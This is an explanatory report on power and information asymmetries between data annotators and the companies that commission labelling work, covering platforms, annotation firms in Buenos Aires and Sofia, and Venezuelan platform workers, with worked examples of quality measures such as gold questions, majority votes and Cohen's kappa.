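# Power asymmetries between data annotators and the requesters who commission their work

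## Who commissions data work, who does it, and what each side can see

Data work is the paid labour of collecting, labelling and checking the data that machine-learning systems learn from, and of rating what those systems produce. Software that detects pedestrians, for instance, usually learns from thousands of photographs in which somebody has drawn a box around each person. Adding such labels is called annotation, and the data workers who do it are called annotators. The requester is the company or research group that wants the labels. It decides what counts as a correct label, but it seldom employs the annotators.

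Requesters usually buy data work in one of two ways. On a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, they post small tasks, which workers in many countries complete at home for a payment per task. Alternatively, a requester can become the client of an annotation firm, which takes a contract for the whole job and assigns it to its own staff, under managers. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied both routes in Latin America between 2019 and 2021, through three platforms operating in Venezuela and one firm in Buenos Aires. The machine-learning practitioners they interviewed had bought work both ways and agreed that platforms cost less and firms deliver better data.

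Much of the research on platforms concerns Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in late 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. Kauffman relied on the site as a full-time job and later organised its workers.

Suppose a company is developing an emergency brake for cars and needs every pedestrian marked in 50,000 street photographs. At this point only the company knows what the labels are for. It also has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, such as whether to include cyclists or reflections in shop windows. The company puts some of the answers in a written guideline, but other questions will only come up when an annotator sees a particular photograph.

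### The job on a platform

The company writes instructions, sets a price per photograph and posts the tasks. The platform already knows a good deal about the people who will see them. According to Kauffman's *Done Data Work?* (2026), applicants for data work answer questions about their demographics, the devices they own and even the music they like. The platform uses the answers to decide which tasks each person may enter, but the requester receives little of this information. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could sort submissions by worker ID in a results table, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review assignments*. From this code, a requester could see that the same account had labelled 400 photographs, but not who used the account or how carefully that person had looked.

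Workers see the instructions, some examples, the price and sometimes the requester's name, which may not reveal who is behind the work. From late 2016 Kauffman, a geologist by training, worked for a requester called GeoHIVE, marking nesting cranes, whales and tortoises on satellite and aerial images. Several years later the instructions changed to marking border crossings, with examples showing footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents, and the task description didn't include the location or purpose. Kauffman stopped after a few sets and, like other workers, began searching for GeoHIVE's owner, which was Maxar Intelligence, a company with contracts from the US Department of Homeland Security and Department of Defense. Kauffman never learned how the labels were used, and accepts that the project may have been harmless.

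That is one worker's recollection, but journalists have found similar arrangements elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen, which recruits gig workers around the world, told them little about the purpose of their tasks while it held $17 million in military contracts. The Bureau says only that workers from places targeted by US forces "may have been" involved unwittingly, and the contracts alone do not show who labelled what. An earlier Bureau investigation, from 2024, found that workers in East Africa and South Asia were unknowingly building systems used to suppress dissent in Russia, according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*.

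When the worker submits the marked photographs, the requester reviews them. On Mechanical Turk, workers were not paid until their work was approved. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work*, requesters could choose how long they had, up to 30 days, before approval became automatic. Amazon held both parties' accounts and handled the money, but told workers that it did not determine whether or when a requester approved their work. A worker who received a rejection might not know which photographs had failed, or by what standard.

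### The job at an annotation firm

If the company hires a firm, its guideline passes through more people. At the Buenos Aires firm, which Miceli and Posada call Alamo, a client would sometimes email the instructions as a PDF to an area manager, who passed them to a project manager. The project manager put together a team and worked with its leader. The team then met to make sure everyone interpreted the instructions the same way.

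*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) gives the fullest account of how annotators are trained and how their work is assigned and checked. It draws on interviews, held between December 2020 and July 2021, with 25 annotators in India, ten managers and other industry experts, and twelve practitioners who relied on annotated data. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving vehicles, so other kinds of annotation may run differently. New staff usually had about two weeks of general training in the tools. Training for a particular project took a few more days, and firms sometimes skipped it when a deadline was close. Each morning a team lead handed out the day's images and explained any changes. A quality analyst, one for every four or five annotators, then checked every label and sent mistakes back for correction the next day. A senior analyst or team lead re-checked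 a random sample, and a project manager made a last check before delivery.

Managers in this chain know far more than a platform operator does, because they have met the staff and spoken to the client, but confidentiality agreements can limit what they pass on. One of Alamo's clients, a large e-commerce company, wanted software to detect forged identity documents, so Alamo asked its workers to photograph their own and their relatives' documents. The request made some workers uneasy. A manager told Miceli and Posada that the task was then to reassure them without revealing much of the client's idea, because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement.

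Annotators' questions go up the same chain. In the Indian firms, a question reached the client only if the team could not settle it, and the client's answer came back through the project lead. The client receives finished files and figures. Alamo sent its clients monthly reports with performance metrics and sometimes shared individual workers' scores. Yet the requesters whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had little idea who the annotators were, how the firm had trained them or how they did the task. Only two of the twelve thought contact with annotators unnecessary, but just one company regularly told annotators how their labels had improved its model. Wang and colleagues conclude that moving the work into firms made annotators harder for requesters to see, because client managers had taken over what little contact a platform might have allowed. This is plausible, but they did not compare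 the same requesters before and after such a move.

### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists divide what a buyer cannot see into hidden types and hidden actions. A hidden type is a characteristic that one party has before the deal and the other cannot observe. In the classic case, from George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the seller of a used car knows whether it is bad and the buyer does not. A hidden action is something one party does after the deal that the other cannot observe. Kenneth Arrow set out this idea in "The Economics of Agency" (1985), where the typical example is a hired person's effort.

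In the pedestrian photographs, hidden type includes the annotator's eyesight, understanding of the guideline's language and knowledge of what a street in the photographed city looks like. Whether the annotator zoomed in on the dark corner of the image is hidden action. The company sees only a photograph without a box, and cannot tell whether the annotator was unable to find the pedestrian, did not bother to look, or read the guideline in a way its author had not foreseen.

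In data work, the worker lacks information as well as the buyer, who is usually the uninformed side in textbook models. Workers may not know whether a requester pays promptly or rejects work freely, or whether their labels will serve a car's brakes or a border patrol. They also can't observe some of the requester's actions, such as whether anyone opened a submission before rejecting it. On Mechanical Turk, a browser add-on called Turkopticon, created by the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, partly remedied this by letting workers review requesters and read one another's reviews. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on crowdsourced annotation, lists Turkopticon among the tools that can help workers overcome the platform's information asymmetries.

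### Gold questions, majority votes and kappa

Requesters have no comparable view of workers, so they use quality proxies, which are observable signs that stand in for the quality they cannot see. There are many such proxies, including approval records and time spent, but a few recur throughout the research on data work.

A gold question is a task that the requester has already answered and mixed in with the ordinary ones. The car company might have its engineers mark 500 photographs, then slip one into every batch of twenty. One requester in the study by Wang and colleagues used hidden tests like these to estimate average performance and find annotators who were struggling. Gold questions catch guessing well, but they don't catch mistakes in the answer key. If the engineers overlooked a child behind a parked van, an annotator who marks the child fails the question.

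With a majority vote, several workers label the same item and the most common answer becomes the label. If three workers each have an 80% chance of being right about a photograph, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But voting can also reduce accuracy. If a confusing instruction leaves each worker with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 35% of the time.

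It is also hard to guarantee that workers answer independently when their standing depends on matching one another. On the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, software judged accuracy by giving workers the same item twice, by using gold questions and, as far as interviews could establish, by comparing workers' answers with one another. Workers' groups responded by circulating guides that helped members stay with the majority. This is sensible for workers, but it means that when a requester receives five matching answers, they may all repeat one person's reading of the task.

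Agreement between annotators can itself be measured. The simplest figure is the share of items on which two people chose the same label, but some of those matches would happen by chance. In "A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales" (1960), the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

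Suppose two annotators sort 100 photographs into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and each uses each answer 50 times. By chance, they would both answer "pedestrian" on 25% of the photographs and "no pedestrian" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If both annotators had answered "pedestrian" 90 times out of 100, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

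Labels can be wrong even when kappa is 1. If the guideline tells annotators to mark only people who are standing or walking, two careful annotators will both leave out a man sitting on the kerb, and the braking system will be trained on labels that omit him. A panel of experts could also agree closely and share an error. Díaz and colleagues cite work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who asked people to judge whether a text expressed a given medical relation. Medical experts were more likely than laypeople to find the relation where the text did not express it, because they already knew it to be true.

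Disagreement among annotators can carry information that a majority vote discards. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) cite survey evidence that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as such. If most of the annotators on a harassment dataset are men, a majority vote can erase the judgement of those who know the subject best, and the published dataset will show only a single label. Denton and colleagues suggest releasing the individual answers alongside the combined one. This would add little for a question such as whether a face appears in a picture.

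### Information and power

All these measures compare workers with an answer key or with one another, and the requester decides what to do with the result. Telling workers more would not change that. If the car company published the purpose of its photographs, its marking criteria and its full record of rejections, workers could choose their tasks better and make fewer avoidable mistakes. But a worker who disagreed with a rejection could still go unpaid if the company alone decided which boxes were correct, could refuse to pay for the others and did not have to answer to anyone.

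An annotator interviewed by Wang and colleagues described a client rejecting his team's labels for roadside grass because they did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. He thought the rule made no sense in some of the images. He knew the data were for self-driving cars, and he reasoned that because such a car keeps 30 centimetres away from any object it detects, nothing on the far side of a fence could matter to it. By his account, his superiors dismissed this argument as laziness.

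On platforms, the same imbalance directly affected workers' pay. Díaz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Janine Berg in which 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. The figure doesn't show how often this happened or how many of the rejections were fair. Some platforms also gave requesters full rights over everything workers submitted, including rejected work. A requester with those rights has little reason to check whether a rejection is fair. If it wrongly rejects a careful submission, it saves the fee and keeps the labels, while the worker loses the payment and, with a lower approval rate, perhaps access to later tasks. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until October 30, a month after the site shut, to approve or reject work already submitted.

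Annotation firms have somewhat more bargaining power. Alamo recorded every change a client made to its instructions and could use the record to show a dissatisfied client that it had done what they asked. Miceli and Posada describe these records as a form of insurance. A worker on Mechanical Turk could also have saved the instructions for every task, but Amazon let the requester who had written them decide whether to pay.

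## Clients' categories in two annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia

A client's guidelines can determine what an annotator is able to say about a photograph before the annotator sees it. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how this happens at two image-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They observed projects at both firms during several weeks of fieldwork in June and July 2019 and held 24 interviews. Most of the interviews were at the two firms, but three were with managers of larger annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and four were with staff of a Berlin computer-vision company that buys labelled images.

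### The two workforces

Both firms practise impact sourcing, deliberately hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups and selling their work at very competitive prices. The Buenos Aires firm, which appears to be the one that Miceli and Posada later called Alamo, employed about 200 data workers, most of them young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods in and around the city. It gave them a steady salary and benefits, which is unusual in an industry that relies on contractors. But it paid USD 1.70 an hour, then Argentina's legal minimum, in a year when prices rose by about 54%, which left them far below the poverty line. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up based on the same fieldwork, reports that most worked four-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that hourly rate, they earned USD 34 a week.

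The Sofia firm was much smaller. Three salaried employees and about 60 freelance contractors, nearly all of them refugees and migrants from the Middle East, handled ten projects for clients mostly in Europe and North America. Contractors worked largely from home and chose their own hours. The firm paid them per picture or sometimes per annotation, at rates that depended on the project's difficulty. Most of those interviewed were satisfied with the pay and flexibility, but many wanted steadier work.

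### Car damage

One of the Sofia firm's clients, a Spanish company, sent photographs of damaged cars. For each photograph, an annotator picked the damaged part, such as a door or tyre, from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and recorded its type and severity. The client supplied its own annotation software and a PDF of step-by-step instructions. It asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish the exact labels, which it considered a strategic advantage.

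An annotator called Ali (all the names are code names) ran the team from day to day. He selected the five other annotators, translated the founder's briefing into Arabic, answered questions in a chat channel and reviewed the pictures. He didn't know what the labels were for and had not asked, because the instructions normally contained everything he needed. Only the founder, Eva, had some idea. She believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to an insurer or perhaps a car rental company.

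Those two uses might call for different labels. A rental company wants to know about every scratch made during the rental, while an insurer may care mainly about the cost of the repair. An annotator who doesn't know about either use cannot tell whether to draw a polygon around a faint scuff on a bumper unless the instructions mention scuffs.

In Eva's experience, mistakes came less from laziness than from people understanding the requirements differently, such as where exactly a scratch begins. When polygons were inconsistent, Ali called the annotators into the office and worked with them for a few hours, in what Eva called alignment meetings. These meetings could get the annotators to agree with one another, but Ali could not tell whether their shared interpretation suited the client's product.

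### Vehicles at a petrol station

The Buenos Aires firm took on a project for which the client provided no categories. The client, a large local company, sent camera footage from a petrol station and wanted the annotators to count and classify the vehicles driving in. The annotators had to devise the categories themselves and make sure that no vehicle belonged to more than one. The client had given the job to several annotation firms as a trial and planned to sign a contract with the best.

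Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first hour-long video together. They began by counting every vehicle, but after a few minutes some of them had lost track. The team leader suggested agreeing on categories first, so that each annotator could count just one kind of vehicle. They soon settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As the counting went on, annotators proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and quality analyst approved them. Then somebody wondered whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

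The team couldn't answer these questions from the footage because they didn't know what this client had in mind. A petrol station planning to widen its lanes would group vehicles by size, and one deciding how much diesel to order would group them by fuel. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they were not used to so much ambiguity. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to take the client's point of view and guess what it would value most.

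Giving each annotator a single category saved time but made the results hard to check, because there was no second count to compare. If one annotator counted an SUV as a car and another counted it as an SUV, the vehicle would be counted twice. Nati did not have enough reviewers to catch such errors and said the client would not pay for cross-checking. She still thought the client would probably buy more hours if the firm could offer quality figures that the client found useful.

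### Faces from a phone gallery

The third project took place in Sofia, where a local company wanted labelled faces for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The pictures looked like the contents of someone's phone, with selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. Eva did not know where they came from or whether the people in them were aware of how the company would use them. The client's instructions fitted into a short email. It told annotators to draw a box around each face, add five keywords of their own to each picture, and label the face from these lists:

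| Attribute | Permitted labels |
|---|---|
| Sex | Male; female |
| Age | Baby, up to 2; boy or girl, 2 to 16; man or woman, 16 to 65; old man or old woman, from 65 |
| Ethnicity | Caucasian; Chinese; Indian; Japanese; Korean; Latino; Afroamerican |

The age groups overlap, so a two-year-old fits two of them. There is no "unsure" option and no label for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the firm's annotators came from. Annotators would have had to pick the nearest of the seven ethnicities for a photograph of someone from their own region.

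The annotators nevertheless found the work straightforward. When the researcher said it would be hard to tell whether somebody was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the area around the person's eyes and replied that everything was clear. He could not remember anyone on the team asking him a question about the project.

They might have disagreed more than he realised. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three workers labelled each person in a set of photographs, using similar attributes and an extra "unsure" option. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of the people, but on ethnicity for only 50.9% and on age group for 48.8%. The kappas were 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.44 for age.

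Miceli and colleagues report in the 2021 follow-up that another client, a Western European maker of identity-verification systems, categorized ethnicity differently. It asked the Sofia firm to collect pictures of Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian faces. Eva thought it very debatable whether these five categories could cover the world. Syrians would be classed as Middle Eastern, and Japanese and Korean people would both be classed as Asian.

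Eva considered the phone project one of the most controversial her firm had taken on, but she doubted that clients would spend time or money on preventing bias. Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, suspected that clients preferred a supplier that didn't ask too many questions. She also held the firm partly responsible, because some of its staff lacked the vocabulary to explain the nuances of race and gender to refugees with a different mother tongue. Drawing on the same fieldwork, Kazimzade and Miceli (2020) argue in *Biased Priorities, Biased Outcomes* that companies put profit and short deadlines ahead of methods that might have prevented biased labels.

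### Who settles a doubtful label

Elisabeth explained that at the Buenos Aires firm, an annotator who couldn't decide, for example, whether a vehicle was an SUV or a van would usually ask a reviewer, whose job was to confirm or correct labels. If the reviewer didn't know, she asked the team leader, who could ask the quality analyst. If the analyst couldn't settle the matter, the firm asked its contact at the client. The client had the final say, and Elisabeth assumed that it had its own hierarchy for such questions. In Sofia the route was shorter, from the annotator to Ali, then to Eva and the client. Eva said that when her firm was unsure about a face, it would ask the client immediately and "usually obey everything that they say".

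Some clients add further checks, such as hiring outside consultants to evaluate a firm's work or sending the same images to several firms and comparing the results. Wang and colleagues found similar layers of review in Indian firms.

Annotators have the least say in this arrangement, although they have watched the most footage. Miceli and colleagues found that at both firms, when two annotators disagreed, asking a superior was more common than discussing the question between themselves or labelling the same batch and measuring their agreement. Asking a superior quickly gets everyone to use the same label, but it leaves no record of any doubt, so an SUV that puzzled four people appears in the finished file simply as a car.

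The Buenos Aires firm kept careful records of mistakes. Nati told Miceli and colleagues that someone from outside the team recorded the percentage of right and wrong labels. The firm corrected errors before the client noticed them, but still recorded who was responsible for each. The 2020 study found no comparable record of who decided doubtful labels or why.

### Quality as what the client expects

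Miceli and colleagues asked people at the two firms, and the managers in Iraq, Kenya and India, what quality meant. Everyone they asked said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects.

They had practical reasons for this. The client knew what it was building and had sometimes gathered the images itself, as with a set of satellite pictures that Eva's firm labelled. It was also paying, and could take the next contract elsewhere. For some labels, the definition is also reasonable. If the Spanish client wants every dent wider than a hand marked as severe, "severe" is the right label for such a dent, because the word has no other fixed meaning in that dataset.

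An accuracy rate based on this definition measures how closely the labels follow the client's decisions. Suppose an annotator classifies 200 vehicles, including 30 SUVs, which she counts as cars. If the client also counts SUVs as cars and she makes no mistakes, her accuracy rate is 100%. If the client later decides that SUVs are a separate category, her accuracy rate for the same labels falls to 85%. A manager who sees only the two figures may wrongly conclude that she has become careless.

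With faces, a client such as a phone company can also be wrong about a person's age, just as a requester can get the answer to a gold question wrong. Social scientists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The accuracy rate may be a valid measure of whether the firm delivered what the client ordered, but it is a poor guide to whether the labels are true.

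### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues used the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power to explain why annotators so seldom questioned the labels. Symbolic power is the authority to impose meanings that then seem legitimate and part of the natural order. Bourdieu calls such meanings arbitrary in the sense that people with the discretion to choose them did so in their own interest and could have chosen differently. Symbolic power works only if others accept the authority of whoever makes the classification and don't notice that it was a choice.

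The study reports that annotators described labels as self-evident. They also assumed that managers and clients knew better than they did, or that whoever was paying had the right to decide. In the petrol station project, the client imposed no categories, but its authority alone led the team to spend its time working out what the client would want.

The best evidence for this interpretation comes from Elisabeth. On an earlier project with clear instructions, she had been certain of her reading until the client told the team that it was all wrong. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along", whereas someone who was merely complying might have said that the client wanted something else.

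Ali's confidence about the faces is harder to interpret. Perhaps he had stopped seeing the categories as anybody's choice, but he may equally have thought that seven ethnicities were good enough for a phone, or preferred not to criticise a client to a visiting researcher in a foreign language. The theory fits too easily here, since an objection would have counted as a struggle over meaning, and his lack of one counts as a sign that the imposition had succeeded. Acceptance was also incomplete. The themes that Miceli and colleagues identified include "moments of subversion" by annotators and teams agreeing on names democratically.

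### The argument of "Studying Up"

In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) used these findings to criticize other research. The title comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who used "studying up" for research on the powerful, whom her discipline had largely neglected. Miceli and her colleagues argue that when labels are bad, researchers tend to look for the cause in the annotators' opinions, politics or habits of thought. One of their examples is a 2019 paper in which Christoph Hube and colleagues argue that crowdworkers' extreme opinions can distort labels and propose a way to reduce the effect.

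Miceli, Posada and Yang find three assumptions behind much of this work: that every item has a true label and bias is a departure from it, that annotators are free enough to follow their own judgement, and that the data get worse when they do. They reply that annotators mostly apply definitions of truth that managers and clients have given them, and can lose their job or their account if they don't.

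Suppose the Sofia firm had replaced its staff on the face project with annotators from every continent and trained them to recognise their own prejudices. The new team might have been better at telling Korean faces from Japanese ones, but it would still have sorted everyone into seven ethnicities, because the client supplied the list. Researchers who studied only the annotators would not ask who wrote the list, or whether a phone needs to classify people by ethnicity at all.

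The commentary gives a similar example. In 2015, Facebook's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as real, and the company cancelled their accounts. More Indigenous names in the training data might have prevented many of these errors. But Facebook would still have decided what counted as a real name and that people needed one to use the site.

Workers who depend heavily on a job are also less able to question its instructions. The Argentine data workers whom Miceli, Posada and Yang interviewed earned about $1.80 an hour, and all were proud of their work. Many had a desk job after generations of informal cleaning and construction work in their families.

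The commentary is not presented as a systematic review, so it can't show how common the three assumptions are. Miceli and Schuessler went further in the Lamarr Institute's 2021 summary, *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, writing that power differentials shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities", although their fieldwork did not measure either effect.

### How well the argument holds up

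The study observed two firms over two months, so its findings cannot represent the whole industry. Miceli and colleagues chose firms over platforms partly because they expected clearer hierarchies there, so finding them was unsurprising. Impact-sourcing firms were also the most willing to give them access, after both sides signed confidentiality agreements. In Sofia, Eva proposed the interviewees, and many of them spoke too little English to answer in depth. In Buenos Aires, the only two annotators interviewed also worked as a reviewer or a technical leader. The Berlin company was not a client of either firm, so much of what the study reports about clients' motives comes from their suppliers.

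Firms that choose their own interviewees presumably want to look good, which makes it more believable that annotators knew little about the purpose of their work. The outside managers and the Berlin staff confirmed that layered checking was common elsewhere. The 2021 follow-up adds interviews with practitioners in Spain and the United States, but its observations come from the same two firms, so it isn't an independent test.

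At both firms, several workers said that clear instructions, simple software and few categories made their work easier, which complicates the argument. Many in Sofia struggled with short deadlines, and contractors paid by the picture lose money when they spend time puzzling over a detail. Miceli and colleagues accept that the hierarchy guided annotators as well as constraining them. But workers can want clear instructions and also want a say in what they contain. The petrol-station team had to invent categories without knowing what they were for, while a contract depended on the result. Its discomfort is little evidence of how workers would respond to a client that explained its purpose and asked for their advice.

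A more serious difficulty is that annotators' own judgement affects labels even when everyone has the same instructions. For *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (2024), Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues recruited 98 people in equal numbers from seven ethnic groups and asked each to estimate the incomes of 14 people from their portraits. The estimates varied with the estimator's ethnicity, and even more with the ethnicity of the person in the portrait. In a second experiment, 210 Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street photographs. Accuracy again differed between ethnic groups, although stereotypes are unlikely to affect how someone draws a box around a car. The researchers could not identify the cause, which might include workers' economic circumstances, and they warned against concluding that some groups are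 better annotators in general.

Such differences do not appear in every task. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers labelled the gender and skin colour of people in 15,762 images, and the researchers found no systematic difference between the labels given by workers from different demographic groups.

Denton and colleagues argue that annotators' social identities and working conditions both influence the data. This fits the evidence better than the claim that power matters much more. Annotators in Sofia could not label a face "Arab" because the client had left that option out, but they could still disagree about whether a face was Korean or Japanese. To find out whether the client's categories or differences between annotators cause more errors, researchers would have to give the same photographs to several teams, changing the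 list of categories for some and the mix of annotators for others.

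## Instructions and penalties for platform workers in Venezuela

An annotator in Sofia who was unsure about a face could ask Ali, who could ask Eva, but most platform workers have nobody to ask and depend on the requester's written instructions. For their 2022 study, Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents from Alamo, the Buenos Aires firm, and from three platforms operating in Venezuela, which they also gave code names. Workers on Clickrating collected information online and judged search results. Those on Tasksource outlined objects in street scenes, mostly for self-driving vehicles, and those on Workerhub classified images, videos and text, often to help websites decide which posts to remove.

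The researchers also signed up to the platforms, tried the tasks and interviewed 31 platform workers in Venezuela by video call. Their other 24 interviews were with ten Alamo workers, six managers of other annotation firms and eight people at companies that buy data work. The study's title borrows the word "dispositif" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. It means the arrangement of written rules, habits, people and equipment through which power works in a setting such as a prison. Miceli and Posada's dispositif of data work includes the instructions, the workers' need for money and the software that scores their answers.

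### What requesters wrote down

Most of the instructions listed the permitted labels, with definitions, examples and counterexamples. Workerhub tasks usually had two to a dozen labels. Tasksource jobs often had several dozen, with separate labels for police cars and ambulances under "cars", for example. When a task offered two labels and an "other", "other" was often only for errors. In one task, workers marked a face as male or female and chose "other" only if the box contained no face.

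Requesters assumed that workers were familiar with American life. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. Clickrating and Tasksource gave instructions only in English, and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors. Most of the workers interviewed knew little English and relied on Google Translate. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, made most of her mistakes on tasks involving bathrooms. She didn't know what an American would call a *lavadero*, the laundry sink with a built-in washboard found in many Latin American homes, and the platform classified what she considered a shower as something else.

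The instructions also changed. One requester originally told workers to use the label "pedestrian" for people sitting on the ground or on a bench, and had evidently not thought about people who sleep in the street. An update introduced the label "pedestrian lying down" for anyone lying on a bench or on the ground, and also for anyone sitting on the ground. A worker who had carefully learned the first rule would now mislabel people sitting on the ground.

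Workers often learned nothing about the requester's plans or the model they were helping to train. Tasksource, a partial exception, put new workers through week-long, unpaid online courses called "boot camps", in which Latin American coaches explained the tasks. Cecilia recalled a coach telling her "to think like a machine and not like a human". The coach explained that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car and a self-driving car later crashed into one, the mistake would be hers. Workers on this platform knew enough about the purpose of their work to feel responsible for an accident, but they had no say in the labels.

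### Classifying race and hate speech

One facial recognition task asked workers to determine the race of the person in a photograph. They had to choose exactly one of six labels: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous. The list that the Sofia firm received had no option for unclear cases. Here workers could choose "Ambiguous", but only if they could not identify the person's race.

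If the photograph shows a black Venezuelan man, "Latinx or Hispanic" fits his origins and "African American" comes closest to his appearance, although he isn't American. A Venezuelan worker may recognise him as a black Latin American, so "Ambiguous" doesn't clearly apply. The 2020 US census asked about race and Hispanic origin in separate questions, so someone could identify as both black and Hispanic. In this task, the worker had to guess whether the requester would first notice the man's race or his Hispanic origin.

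Many of the Latin American workers interviewed said that this kind of classification made no sense to them. Miceli and Posada trace the list to American ideas of a "protected group". Based on the document, they suggest that the requester wanted to reduce its legal risks in the United States. A company checking whether its software works equally well for groups protected by US law would have good reason to use such a list, but it would get unreliable answers from workers who classify people differently.

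Gonzalo, who worked for Workerhub, had to identify hateful posts on social media. The requester supplied many examples, but he said the real posts were never so basic and he had to interpret the context himself. He said the requester would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would. If he followed his own reading, the requester would mark him wrong.

The phrase, a demand to expel Latinos, seems to count as hate speech. The instructions for a similar task defined hate speech as "discrimination, disparagement, negativity, or violence" against a person or group because of a protected attribute, and US anti-discrimination law covers race and national origin. Miceli and Posada present Gonzalo's case as an example of requesters imposing their worldview. That may be right, but this requester may have had a narrower rule than the one in the similar task, or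 a reasonable rule that it applied badly. Gonzalo could not find out which, because he had no way to contact the requester.

In another Workerhub task, workers judged whether images were racist. One image that Miceli and Posada saw showed cartoon figures in kippahs inside an oven. They considered it plainly antisemitic, but the requester had told workers not to treat such content as racist. The requester may have meant to handle religious hatred in a separate task. Even so, a worker who followed the instruction would have grouped this image with harmless ones, such as holiday photos.

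### What an accuracy score rewards

On Tasksource and Workerhub, a bar at the top of the screen showed each worker's accuracy score, the percentage of submitted tasks the platform had judged accurate. Workerhub's bar also showed earnings and the time spent on each task. The labels appeared in a sidebar, and workers could not add to them or suggest changes.

Suppose Gonzalo is certain that a post is hateful but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the requester has labeled it "hate speech". Answering "none" gives him a 70% chance of matching the requester, so he maximizes his expected score by giving the answer he believes is wrong. If he disagrees with the requester about ten posts in every 100, honest answers will earn him a score of 90% at most. A colleague who has no views on hate speech but can predict the requester's labels could score 100%.

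As with the Spanish client's "severe" dents, it can be fair to test whether workers' answers match the requester's, provided that the instructions state the rule. A large social media company asked Clickrating workers to decide whether posts were "building awareness", by which it meant informing people about a brand or product. A post praising a restaurant's food and karaoke counted, but one that only mentioned eating there did not.

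Other requesters asked workers for their own judgement but still threatened them with penalties. One requester told workers in its instructions that it valued their "individual opinion", then warned that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". A worker with an unusual opinion couldn't know whether the requester would consider it low quality. Dean, a machine-learning engineer at a German computer-vision company, told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines".

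When the software showed a worker the same item again, it treated a changed answer as spam. This tests construct reliability, which is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. A worker who labels every shower as a bathtub therefore passes, while one who rereads the instructions halfway through the job, realises what the requester meant and starts answering correctly can fail.

### Bans and unpaid work

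Workers risked bans and unpaid work as well as lower scores. One requester described its task as a "high paying job" and told workers that unless their answers were careful and accurate they would "unfortunately be banned", adding a sad face. Another supplied laser scans of streets, some of which were faulty, so that walls and parked cars appeared to slide around. Workers had to check the entire scene for such shifts before starting. If a shift made an object at least 0.3 metres larger than normal, they had to cancel the task, and the instructions warned in capitals that they would not be paid for working on it. Workers therefore lost the time they spent on the requester's faulty scans.

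All the platform workers interviewed said that algorithms often banned them from tasks after rating their performance as poor. Rodolfo said that Tasksource would expel people who had followed the instructions thoroughly if it counted their results as wrong. Workerhub shut Juan out of his account without giving a reason, although his accuracy was high. He could have asked in the platform's channel on Discord, a chat service, but he believed that asking questions also got people banned. He opened another account with the same email address and worked for a week before Workerhub banned him again without paying him.

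Bans were especially costly because workers could not withdraw their earnings until they reached a minimum of $5 to $12. Those who fell short had to wait another week, and those banned before reaching the minimum lost what they had earned. Miceli and Posada call this "institutionalized wage theft". Workers earned about $20 a week on average, so a $12 minimum put more than half a week's income at risk.

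A platform may also penalise workers for conditions it can't detect. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports that old computers, slow connections and frequent power cuts made Venezuelans more likely to make mistakes and lose payment. An accuracy score can fall because a worker lost concentration or because the power failed during a task.

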